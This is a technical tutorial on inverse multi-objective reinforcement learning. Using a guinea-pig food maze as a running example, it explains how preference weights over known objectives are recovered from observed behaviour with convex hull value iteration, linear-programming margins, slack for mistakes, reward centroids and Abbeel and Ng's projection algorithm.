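# Inverse multi-objective reinforcement learning: recovering preference weights from behaviour

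## Recovering weights when the objectives are known

Inverse multi-objective reinforcement learning is the task of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, how heavily the agent weighs each of several known objectives. For example, a driver cares about speed and about the distance to the car in front. An observer who can measure both may want to know how much speed the driver would give up for a little more distance. The answer is a weight vector, with one number per objective. The observed agent, called the demonstrator, may be a person, a trained program or a language model.

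People find preference weights hard to state. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) describes a portfolio manager who wants to favour profit over low risk but cannot say whether the weight on profit should be 0.7 or 0.8, even though a small error can lead to a very different investment policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) notes that setting weights also means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Records of actual choices, however, often already exist.

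One reason to recover weights instead of copying the recorded behaviour is that a copy is tied to the conditions in which the demonstrator acted. Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even slight changes in the environment can make a copied policy unusable, while a description of the agent's goals still applies. Lu (2023), in *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making*, considers a more competitive use, in which an agent that knows its opponent's weights can plan around them.

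### Rewards, returns and weights

The usual model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process,

$$M = (S, A, T, \gamma, r).$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and it does not depend on earlier states or actions. The reward $r$ is the amount gained at each step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

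A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Discounting turns the stream of rewards that follows into one total, the return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.729.

In the multi-objective version each step yields a reward vector, with one amount for each of $d$ objectives:

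$$\mathbf{r}(s,a) = \big(r_1(s,a), \dots, r_d(s,a)\big).$$

A policy then has a return vector, the expected discounted total on each objective:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

Return vectors do not always rank policies, since one policy may do better on speed and worse on safety. Linear scalarization settles the matter by multiplying each entry by its weight and adding:

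$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i V_i^{\pi}.$$

The weights are normally non-negative and sum to 1. Weighting the totals at the end gives the same result as weighting each step's reward vector and then taking the total, because discounting, averaging and weighting are all linear. So once $\mathbf{w}$ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-reward problem that ordinary algorithms can solve. Roijers and colleagues warn that non-linear ways of combining objectives can break this property, in which case standard methods no longer apply.

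### The guinea-pig maze

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, illustrate this with a guinea pig in a familiar maze. Four locations hold food. The animal knows what is at each one, runs to one of them, eats, and returns to its cage. Because each run yields one meal and the example ignores differences in distance, each location's reward vector is also the return vector of the policy of going there. Different guinea pigs have different tastes. Chester likes only hay, Milo likes only carrot, and Louis likes both equally.

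| Location | (hay, carrot) | Chester's score, weights (1, 0) | Milo's score, weights (0, 1) | Louis's score, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | **1** | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | **1** | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

Chester goes to location 1, Milo to location 2 and Louis to location 3. None of them picks location 4, and Barrett and Narayanan observe that no guinea pig with linear weights ever would. This is a little surprising, since location 4 is not plainly worse than any one of the others. It has more hay than location 3 and more carrot than location 1. But suppose an animal goes to location 1 on a quarter of its runs and to location 3 on the rest. By the mixing rule in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), its average meal is the same mixture of the two reward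 vectors, (0.7, 0.45), which has as much hay as location 4 and more carrot. The mixture can never score higher than the better of locations 1 and 3, so one of those two beats location 4 for every choice of weights.

We can add a fourth animal, which is not in Barrett and Narayanan's paper. It requires at least 0.7 hay, and among the locations with enough hay it chooses the one with the most carrot. Locations 1 and 4 qualify, and it goes to location 4. Its behaviour is consistent, but no weight vector produces it. Roijers and colleagues describe such constraints as taking priority over the other objectives, so a policy that fails the constraint ranks below any policy that meets it, however good its other totals.

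The fourth animal's demand has to hold on every run. If it wanted 0.7 hay only on average, the quarter-and-three-quarters mixture would serve it better. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their example is a commuter who may want to balance cost against comfort over many journeys or within each one, and each case needs a different method.

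### The inverse problem

The inverse problem is to infer the weights $\mathbf{w}$ from observed behaviour, rather than derive behaviour from known weights. The analyst knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and reward vectors. For example, an experimenter who knows where the hay and the carrots are sees an unfamiliar guinea pig run to location 3 and wants to know its tastes. Barrett and Narayanan propose reversing their method in this way near the end of their paper, for an agent that always acts optimally.

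Inferring weights from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are connected. Lu assumes that the demonstrator's policy is optimal or near-optimal, so that its average rewards depend only on its preferences and on how the environment responds. Other methods make different assumptions, which account for much of the disagreement among them. Even strict optimality seldom determines a single set of weights. Location 3 is the best choice for Louis, but also for animals that lean somewhat towards hay or towards carrot, so a whole region of weights shares the same optimal policy.

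General inverse reinforcement learning does not assume that the objectives are known. In Arora and Doshi's definition, the analyst has the decision process without its reward function and must find a reward that best explains a policy or a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). The reward may be a weighted sum of features, but it may also be a neural network, in which case the method has to discover what the demonstrator cares about as well as how much. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. A list of known objectives has to be correct, but it removes much of this freedom. In the maze, the two weights sum to 1, which leaves one unknown number between 0 and 1 and rules out the all-zero solution.

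In a separate family of methods, the analyst asks the decision-maker questions. Lu and colleagues review four of these methods. In one, the analyst asks for comparisons, rankings or clusterings of outcomes and fits a statistical model to the answers. In another, the analyst uses each answer to narrow the set of possible weights. Questions can target an unclear trade-off that a demonstrator may never face. But they take up the user's time, and they don't help when only a record of behaviour survives or when the demonstrator is an opponent.

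*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) uses the name "multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning" for a different task, in which people compare pairs of behaviours and the algorithm learns the reward vector itself. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also covers learning a reward vector from comparisons, but lets the person answer that two trajectories are incomparable because each is better on some objective. The learner is given the number of objectives but not how much of each a trajectory delivers. In the maze example, this is like an experimenter knowing that there are two foods but not where they are.

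### Where the linear reward came from

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 as extracting a reward function from behaviour. When the states are few, the requirement that the demonstrator acts optimally is a finite list of inequalities, each comparing the chosen action with an alternative in one state. When the states are continuous, the list is infinite. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), Ng and Russell therefore sampled some of the inequalities, assumed that the reward is a linear combination of features, and penalised violations softly in case no such reward makes the behaviour exactly optimal. The linear reward was thus an assumption that made the problem solvable, not a finding about what people or animals want.

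Abbeel and Ng base their method on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of state features, $R^*(s) = \mathbf{w}^* \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}(s)$. For a driver, the feature vector $\boldsymbol{\phi}(s)$ might record whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations, $\boldsymbol{\mu}(\pi)$, are the expected discounted totals of these features, and its value is $\mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}(\pi)$. Writing $\mathbf{r}$ for $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ and $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ for $\boldsymbol{\mu}(\pi)$ gives the formulas of the multi-objective problem. Abbeel and Ng note that letting the features depend on the action as well as the state changes nothing. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, switch from one notation to the other within a few lines and treat "preferences"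 and feature weights as the same thing.

Conventions still differ slightly. Abbeel and Ng allow negative weights and require only that their absolute values sum to at most 1. Multi-objective researchers more often keep the weights positive and put the minus sign in the reward, as Barrett and Narayanan do when they score an enemy attack as −1.

The larger difference is that Abbeel and Ng want a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's, whereas multi-objective researchers want the weights themselves and call the task preference inference. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the true weights. They also show that if the true reward is only approximately linear, the loss in performance stays in proportion to the largest error in the approximation. This is reassuring for someone building a robot driver but much less so for someone who wants the weights, because two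 quite different weight vectors can lead to equally good driving. Lu and colleagues distinguish this use of "preference", a weight vector over known objectives, from its use in work on human feedback, where it means a ranking of one behaviour above another.

### What the analyst can observe

Sometimes the only evidence is a handful of human trajectories. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) infers a weight vector from one human demonstration, assuming that the person's preferences are linear and do not change. The method adjusts the weights by gradient descent from several starting points, one of which weights every objective equally. A single run may be enough in the maze if the animal always behaves the same way. If the environment is random or the demonstrator's behaviour varies, one trajectory gives a poor estimate of the return vector, and more computation cannot replace the missing runs.

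Trained agents can easily supply trajectories, and Lu and colleagues generate all the training data for their inference model from a simulated agent. Some experiments with simulated demonstrators are small, however. Shah and colleagues took ten trajectories from each of two demonstrators, one that preferred to walk on grass and one that preferred rocks, and shuffled them together without labels. Their algorithm had to recover both sets of weights and work out which squares of the grid were forbidden. It found the forbidden water squares, but it also marked some permitted squares as forbidden because no trajectory had crossed them, and it could not tell squares the demonstrators had ignored from squares they were not allowed to enter.

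Access to the agent's action probabilities is better still. If a simulated guinea pig goes to location 3 with probability 0.61, the analyst can read that number directly, whereas a hundred observed runs would give an estimate with a standard error of about five percentage points. The probabilities also cover states that the agent rarely reaches. For an artificial agent, though not for a person, the analyst may also have the parameters and saved copies from training. With the parameters, the analyst can calculate how a small change in the policy would affect each objective, and the saved copies show which changes the agent actually went through.

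*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) infers the weights from scores instead. Its agent first learns to act well for any weight vector. On a new task, the agent receives only a single score for what it does, which combines the objectives using hidden weights, and it searches for the weights that account for the scores. It needs very few trajectories to make a reasonable estimate, but someone has to supply the scores, and a passive observer of a guinea pig does not have them.

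Mindermann and Armstrong proved that even a completely known policy cannot be uniquely split into a reward function and a planning procedure. In the maze, for example, Chester goes to location 1 because he loves hay and chooses well, but a guinea pig that loved only carrot and always chose the worst option available would go there too.

### When the scale of the weights matters

Multiplying all of Louis's weights by 20 also multiplies every score in his column by 20. Location 3 is still the best, so a guinea pig that always takes the best option behaves exactly as before. Barrett and Narayanan can therefore let the weights sum to 1 without losing anything, because the weights describe relative preferences. The weights also depend on the units of the reward vector. If the experimenter recorded hay in half-portions, every hay figure would double, and Louis's weights would become one third and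 two thirds even though his tastes had not changed.

Noisy choice is another matter. Many methods assume that the probability of an option grows exponentially with its score. Shah and colleagues use a rule of this kind for whole trajectories, and in the maze it becomes

$$P(\text{location } j) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_j}}{\sum_k e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_k}}.$$

With weights (0.5, 0.5), Louis now goes to location 3 on 27% of runs, barely more often than anywhere else. With weights (10, 10), he goes there on 61% of runs, to location 4 on 22%, and to each of the other two on 8%. The ratio of the hay weight to the carrot weight is the same in both cases, but the behaviour is very different.

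To keep the two apart, one can fix the sum of the weights at 1 and multiply the score by a separate rationality parameter, $\beta$, as Cherukuri and Lala do in their model of noisy comparisons. The exponent becomes $\beta\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_j$. At $\beta = 0$ the guinea pig chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it settles on the best location. Only the product $\beta \mathbf{w}$ affects the choices, so weights (10, 10) with $\beta = 1$ predict the same choices as weights (0.5, 0.5) with $\beta = 20$.

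## Which weights make the observed behaviour optimal

The strictest assumption is that the demonstrator always takes a best action under its own weights. Inference then rules out every weight vector under which another action would have scored higher than the one taken, and the answer is the set of weight vectors that remain.

In the maze, let $h$ be the weight on hay, so that carrot has weight $1-h$. The scores of the four locations are then

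$$h, \qquad 1-h, \qquad 0.6, \qquad 0.4 + 0.3h.$$

Location 1 has the highest score when $h$ is above 0.6, location 2 when $h$ is below 0.4, and location 3 in between. Roijers and colleagues point out that this pattern is general. Under linear scalarization, every policy's score is a linear function of the weights, and the best achievable score is the maximum of these functions, which is piecewise linear and convex. A policy's weight region is the set of weights for which it achieves this maximum. The weights at which the best policy changes, here 0.4 and 0.6, are called corner weights.

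No hay weight makes location 4 optimal, because it needs a weight of at least 2/3 to match location 3 and at most 4/7 to match location 1. The set of possible weights is therefore empty for the fourth animal, which insists on 0.7 hay.

### Convex hull value iteration

With four options the analyst can simply compare them all. Longer problems have far too many policies for that. For a known weight vector, the standard shortcut is value iteration, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones. It repeatedly updates $Q_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a)$, the score of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards:

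$$Q_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\mathbf{w}}(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum is the obstacle, because the best next action depends on $\mathbf{w}$. Barrett and Narayanan therefore keep every value vector that could be the maximum for some weighting. Their convex hull value iteration stores a set of vectors $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ in place of one number:

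$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\, \text{hull} \bigcup_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

One update has four steps:

1. For each possible next state, pool the vectors of all the actions available there.
2. Discard every vector that is not an extreme point of the convex hull. If the weights cannot be negative, discard also the extreme points that only a negative weight would favour.
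3. Multiply each next state's set by $\gamma$ and by the probability of reaching that state. Then form every sum that takes one vector from each set, and prune again.
4. Add the reward vector for the current step.

The algorithm repeats this for all states and actions until the sets settle.

For example, suppose the maze begins with a fork. The left tunnel leads to locations 1 and 2, the right tunnel leads to locations 3 and 4, and discounting is negligible. The set for the right tunnel includes both of its vectors, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4), because an animal already on the right prefers location 4 if its hay weight is above 2/3. At the fork, the algorithm pools all four vectors and removes location 4's, because an animal with that hay weight would do better by going left.

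When chance affects the outcome, a plan's value is a probability-weighted sum. Suppose a trapdoor drops the animal on the left or the right with equal probability. A plan specifies a choice for each side, so there are four plans, with average meals of (0.8, 0.3), (0.85, 0.2), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.35, 0.7). Pruning removes the last one, which takes the carrot on the left but the hay-heavy mixture on the right. The carrot is best only below a hay weight of 0.5 and the mixture only above 2/3, so no single weight makes both choices optimal.

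The stored sets still contain an optimal policy for every weighting. For any fixed $\mathbf{w}$, the highest score on the right side of the update is a maximum over sums whose terms come from separate sets, so it equals the sum of the separate maxima. Taking the highest score on both sides therefore gives ordinary value iteration for $\mathbf{w}$, and the sets converge in as many sweeps as ordinary value iteration.

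### From observed actions back to weights

Once the sets are known, each observed action rules out some weights. Action $a$ in state $s$ is consistent with

$$W(s,a) = \Big\{\mathbf{w} : \max_{\mathbf{q}\in\mathcal{Q}(s,a)} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q} \;\ge\; \max_{\mathbf{q}\in\mathcal{Q}(s,a')} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q} \ \text{ for every } a'\Big\},$$

and the analyst intersects these sets over all observations.

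If the animal turns left at the fork, its hay weight is either at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, because the left tunnel suits both animals that favour hay and those that favour carrots. These two ranges are separate because one action can belong to several policies, whereas the weights that make a complete policy optimal always form a single convex region. The animal then runs to the hay, which requires a hay weight of at least 0.5, leaving only weights of at least 0.6. The fourth animal turns right, which requires a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and then picks location 4, which requires at least 2/3. Each of these actions is optimal for some weights, but no weight makes both optimal.

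Barrett and Narayanan did not test this inverse use. Their experiment runs forwards, on a grid world like those in strategy games. An agent leaves its home base to collect two resources and carry them back. Two squares hold enemies. Each time the agent steps on one, it has a 10% chance of an attack, which costs it a penalty of 1 and everything it is carrying and sends it home. With a discount factor of 0.9, six policies are optimal for some non-negative weighting of enemy attacks, resource 1 and resource 2:

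- fetch resource 2 directly, avoiding both enemies;
- fetch both resources, passing through both enemies;
- fetch resource 1, passing through the first enemy in both directions;
- fetch both, avoiding the first enemy but passing through the second;
- fetch resource 1, avoiding both enemies;
- fetch resource 1, passing through the first enemy only once.

The six regions divide a triangle of possible weights. An observer could use this map in reverse, from behaviour to weights, to tell a cautious collector of resource 1 from a reckless one by route alone, since both return with the same resource.

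### The cost of finding every region

The hull operations multiply the computation time of ordinary reinforcement learning by $O(n^{2\lfloor d/2 \rfloor})$, where $n$ is the number of points on a hull and $d$ is the number of objectives. With 20 points, the factor is roughly 160,000 for four objectives and 64 million for six. Faster specialised methods exist for two and three objectives, and Barrett and Narayanan expect up to about five to be manageable. But $n$ can also be very large. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weighting, and there are $|A|^{|S|}$ of them, or about $10^{15}$ for a five-by-five grid with four moves.

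Building the collection of policies one at a time takes less computation. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) do this in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, using a theorem of Roijers that a partial collection falls furthest short of the optimum at one of its corner weights, which include the extremes where one objective has all the weight. In the maze, solving for a hay weight of 1 gives location 1, and solving for 0 gives location 2. These two locations tie at 0.5, so 0.5 is the next weight to try, and solving for it gives location 3. The new corners are 0.4 and 0.6. Neither yields anything better, so the search ends after five runs of an ordinary single-reward solver, without having to consider location 4.

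*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) reduces the computation further. If every state can be a starting state, the achievable return vectors fill a convex polytope with deterministic policies at its vertices, and neighbouring vertices almost always differ in the action taken in just one state. The paper's algorithm solves a single-reward problem once and then moves from vertex to neighbouring vertex. In the inverse problem, the region of weights for which a policy is optimal borders only the regions of its neighbours, so an analyst who has the demonstrator's complete policy can find its region without computing the rest of the hull.

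### One inequality for each state and action

Ng and Russell's linear-programming method from 2000 uses exactly those comparisons. With known objectives it goes as follows. The analyst first computes, separately for each objective, the policy's value vector $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s)$ from every state, and then the vector for trying some other action once and returning to the policy:

$$\mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s').$$

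Neither depends on the weights. The policy is optimal exactly when no such one-off change would help:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \big(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s) - \mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the inequality from Bellman's optimality condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The immediate reward then cancels, leaving a comparison between the futures that the two actions lead to. In the five-by-five grid, 75 inequalities describe the whole weight region. The analyst must know the demonstrator's action in every state, since $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ depends on the whole policy. Convex hull value iteration can work from a few observed actions, because it has already computed what an optimal agent would do afterwards.

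Requiring the weights to sum to 1 excludes the all-zero reward, but an objective that the demonstrator cannot affect can cause a similar problem. Suppose the experimenter lists water as a third objective and every location has the same water bowl. A guinea pig that cares only about water has no reason to prefer one location to another, so putting all the weight on water makes every run optimal, including the fourth animal's. Such objectives should be left off the list.

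The inequalities normally leave a whole region, and Ng and Russell add a rule for choosing one point in it. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the rule maximizes the gap between the chosen action and the next-best one, summed over states:

$$\max_{\mathbf{w}} \; \sum_s \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \mathbf{w} \cdot \big(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s) - \mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)\big).$$

The original also penalizes large rewards, and the Brown University slides add an upper limit on them, because otherwise scaling up the reward could increase the gap indefinitely. Weights that must sum to 1 can't be scaled up this way, so they need neither the penalty nor the limit.

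For an animal that goes to location 3, the rule gives a hay weight of about 0.46. This is below the midpoint of the region, which runs from 0.4 to 0.6, even though locations 1 and 2 are mirror images. Location 4 shifts the answer towards carrot because it is the closest competitor when hay has a high weight, although no linear animal would go there.

A small change in the definition of the margin changes the answer again. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) describes a version that adds up the gaps to all the alternatives, not just the next-best one. In the maze this gives exactly 0.4, a corner weight at which the animal would be equally happy with pure carrot. Both versions give a hay weight of 1 for any animal that goes to location 1, so an animal with a true weight of 0.65 would appear to care nothing for carrots. The margin rule is a reasonable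 way to find a reward that reproduces the behaviour by a clear margin, but there is no particular reason to expect it to find the demonstrator's weights.

### When the demonstrator makes a mistake

If we assume exact optimality, a single mistake can rule out every weight. Suppose Chester goes to the hay 99 times and then, distracted, once to the carrot. The first 99 runs are optimal only if the hay weight is at least 0.6, and the last only if it is at most 0.4, so no weight makes all 100 runs optimal.

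Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, consider linear rewards over a fixed number of steps. They prove that if there is no step at which a hyperplane separates the features of the demonstrator's actions from those of the actions it rejected, only the all-zero reward makes the demonstrator optimal. If the weights must sum to 1, the all-zero reward is excluded too, so no valid weights make the demonstrator optimal.

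A mistake can also produce a precise but wrong answer, which is harder for the analyst to notice than an empty set. If Louis goes to location 3 nine times and to location 1 once, the two regions touch at a single point, so the method returns a hay weight of exactly 0.6, even though his true weight is 0.5.

The usual repair is to let the demonstrator violate the inequalities at a price. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets this out as a quadratic programme with a slack variable $\xi_{sa}$ for each state and action. In the notation used here it is

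$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,\xi \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{w}\|^2 + C \sum_{s,a} \xi_{sa} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{w} \cdot \big(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s) - \mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)\big) \ge 1 - \xi_{sa}$$

for every action other than the demonstrator's. The constant $C$ sets the price of a violation. The weights here are free to grow until the margin reaches 1, and the analyst can rescale them afterwards. The hard-margin programme in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has no slack. It rules out the zero reward by demanding a strict margin everywhere, so it works only for a demonstrator that is strictly optimal. Maximum margin planning, which Arora and Doshi also review, varies the required margin instead: a policy that visits very different states from the demonstrator's has to lose by more than one that nearly copies it.

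A simpler variant keeps the weights summing to 1 and gives each observed choice one slack, equal to its shortfall from the best available score. Minimizing total slack therefore minimizes total regret. For Chester's hundred runs, the minimum is at a hay weight of 0.6, the edge of the correct region. One mistake no longer ruins the result, but the estimate is still far from his true weight of 1. Above 0.6, the 99 good runs have zero slack whatever the weight, so the bad run alone determines where in the region the answer falls.

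The fourth animal follows its own rule perfectly, but the rule is not a weighting (methods for non-linear trade-offs come later). Minimizing regret gives 0.6 for this animal as well, with a shortfall of only 0.02 per run, so an analyst would probably conclude that it is slightly careless and has a mild taste for hay. Slack lets the method tolerate both errors by the animal and errors in the model, and a small total slack does not show which kind occurred.

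Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow for mistakes by setting a maximum regret $\epsilon$ for each demonstrator in advance. A reward stays in the set if the demonstrator's regret under it is at most $\epsilon$. When several demonstrators share one reward, the method takes the intersection of their sets. Suppose two guinea pigs have the same tastes. One is reliable and goes to location 3, which puts the hay weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The other is lazy and goes to location 4, which, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, puts the weight between 0.5 and 0.64. The intersection is 0.5 to 0.6, so the lazy animal's choice halves the range obtained from the reliable one.

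Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and that enough varied but imperfect ones make it possible to recover the rewards of an optimal demonstrator whom nobody observed. The results depend heavily on the allowances. An allowance that is too small can exclude the true weights, and one that is too large rules out almost nothing. A laboratory may be able to estimate the right allowance for agents it trained itself, but estimating one for a person is much harder. Lazzati and colleagues take a related approach, grading rewards by how compatible they are with the demonstrations instead of classifying them as possible or impossible.

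### Reporting the region or a point in it

Even with a flawless demonstrator, the analyst has to decide whether to report one compatible reward or all of them. Lazzati and colleagues favour describing the full set, because any rule for picking one reward adds an assumption that the behaviour does not support. They concede that, for general rewards, this set is a continuum that no practical algorithm can list. They also prove that the number of demonstrations needed to learn it grows with the number of states, unless the analyst already knows the demonstrator's policy. With a few known objectives, the set is much easier to describe, because a region in two or three dimensions can be written as a short list of inequalities.

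The choice matters when the weights are used for prediction. Suppose the animal that went to location 3 now has to choose between (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). It should take the hay-heavy dish if its hay weight is above about 0.43. The next-best margin rule gives a weight of 0.46, which predicts the hay-heavy dish, while the summed-gap rule gives 0.4, which predicts the balanced one. The region from 0.4 to 0.6 includes weights that predict either dish, so it accurately reflects what the experimenter knows. Offering the animal this pair would therefore be a good next experiment.

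If a decision is needed anyway, there is a case for using the middle of the region. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three approaches: taking any compatible reward and hoping it is right, which they call overly optimistic; guarding against the worst one, which they call potentially too conservative; and minimizing average regret over all of them. They prove that the policy with the least average regret is optimal for the centroid, the set's centre of mass, because scores are linear in the reward. In the maze, with all hay weights equally plausible, the centroid for location 3 is 0.5.

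Treating all weights as equally plausible does not make all policies equally likely. If hay weights are uniform between 0 and 1, an optimal guinea pig goes to location 1 with probability 0.4, to location 2 with probability 0.4 and to location 3 with probability 0.2. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform distribution over general rewards also makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed any behaviour. They regard this as a bias and reshape the distribution so that every deterministic policy has an equal share. The centroid then assigns a reward of 1 to each action the demonstrator took in the states it visited and 0 to the alternatives there. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, they transferred the demonstrator's behaviour to a version with the arrow actions reversed, and the policy based on this centroid largely repeated the original actions.

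Their correction makes less sense when the objectives are known. The simple centroid rewards individual actions and contains nothing about hay or carrot. A distribution over weights should describe the guinea pigs' tastes, and these don't depend on the maze. Giving the three usable locations equal shares would mean assuming that balanced tastes are more common because the experimenter built location 3.

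The size of a policy's region depends on the exchange rates between it and its neighbours. An animal that moves from location 1 to location 3 loses 0.4 hay and gains 0.6 carrot, so it is indifferent when hay is worth one and a half times as much as carrot, which is a hay weight of 0.6. Moving on to location 2 loses 0.6 hay and gains 0.4 carrot, so the animal is indifferent at a hay weight of 0.4. Location 3's region lies between these two weights, and it would be thinner if the exchange rates were closer together. Without location 4, and with only 0.51 of each food at location 3, the region would run from 0.49 to 0.51.

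Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé, in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured how unevenly optimal policies can divide the weight space. In their test, a submarine searches a grid containing ten treasures, trading off travel time, treasure value and water pressure. Ten policies are each optimal for some weighting, but one of them is optimal across 95% of the weight space, probably partly because the treasure values are much larger numbers than the time penalties. Trying every weight combination in steps of 0.001 found only seven of the ten policies, while a search that kept subdividing the areas where neighbouring weights gave different policies found all ten.

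An analyst can infer a submarine's weights almost exactly if it follows a rare policy, but learns almost nothing about them if it follows the dominant one. An analyst who tried only the weights on that same grid, about half a million combinations, would find none that reproduced the three missing policies, and might conclude that demonstrators following those policies were irrational when they were in fact optimal.

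## Matching the demonstrator's totals on each objective

The methods so far test the demonstrator's choices one action at a time. A coarser test compares the demonstrator's return vector with those of other policies. The analyst then doesn't need to know what the demonstrator would do in states it never visited, and an occasional mistake shifts the return vector slightly instead of ruling out every weight vector. Abbeel and Ng's method uses this comparison and doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal. They wanted to find a good policy, but later researchers used the same iterative procedure to estimate weights, which is harder.

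### The projection algorithm

The algorithm builds a mixture of policies and brings the mixture's totals steadily closer to the demonstrator's. Let $\mathbf{V}^E$ be the demonstrator's return vector and $\bar{\mathbf{V}}$ the mixture's.

1. Estimate $\mathbf{V}^E$ by averaging the discounted totals over the recorded trajectories.
2. Pick any policy to start the mixture, and compute its return vector $\bar{\mathbf{V}}$.
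3. Propose the weights $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{V}^E - \bar{\mathbf{V}}$. An objective on which the mixture falls short gets a positive weight, and one on which it has too much gets a negative weight.
4. Stop if the length of $\mathbf{w}$, which is the distance between the two return vectors, is at most a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.
5. Find the best policy for $\mathbf{w}$ with an ordinary single-reward algorithm, and compute its return vector $\mathbf{V}^{\text{new}}$.
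6. Move $\bar{\mathbf{V}}$ to the point nearest $\mathbf{V}^E$ on the line through $\bar{\mathbf{V}}$ and $\mathbf{V}^{\text{new}}$, then return to step 3.

The last step gives the algorithm its name, because it projects the demonstrator's totals onto a line:

$$\bar{\mathbf{V}} \leftarrow \bar{\mathbf{V}} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{V}^{\text{new}} - \bar{\mathbf{V}}), \qquad \alpha = \frac{(\mathbf{V}^{\text{new}} - \bar{\mathbf{V}})\cdot(\mathbf{V}^E - \bar{\mathbf{V}})}{\|\mathbf{V}^{\text{new}} - \bar{\mathbf{V}}\|^2}.$$

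Here $\alpha$ is the new policy's share of the mixture. An agent following the mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each run and uses it until the end.

Suppose a guinea pig goes to location 3, with totals (0.6, 0.6), and the algorithm starts from location 2, with totals (0, 1). Location 2 has 0.6 too little hay and 0.4 too much carrot, so the first proposed weights are (0.6, −0.4), and location 1 is the best response. On the line between locations 2 and 1, the point nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is the even mixture, (0.5, 0.5). This is 0.1 short on both foods, so the next weights are (0.1, 0.1), or (0.5, 0.5) after rescaling. Location 3 is best for these weights and matches the animal's totals exactly, so the algorithm stops.

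If it starts from location 4 instead, it finds the same match but ends with a hay weight of 0.46. Both answers are inside the correct region of 0.4 to 0.6, and they differ only because of the arbitrary choice of starting point.

If the animal instead goes to location 1, every other location has less hay and more carrot, so the proposed carrot weight is negative wherever the algorithm starts. Starting from location 2, it stops with weights (1, −1), which describe an animal that dislikes carrot as much as it likes hay. These weights reproduce the behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng allow negative weights. But, as with the margin rules, an animal that goes to location 1 and likes carrot would get the same description.

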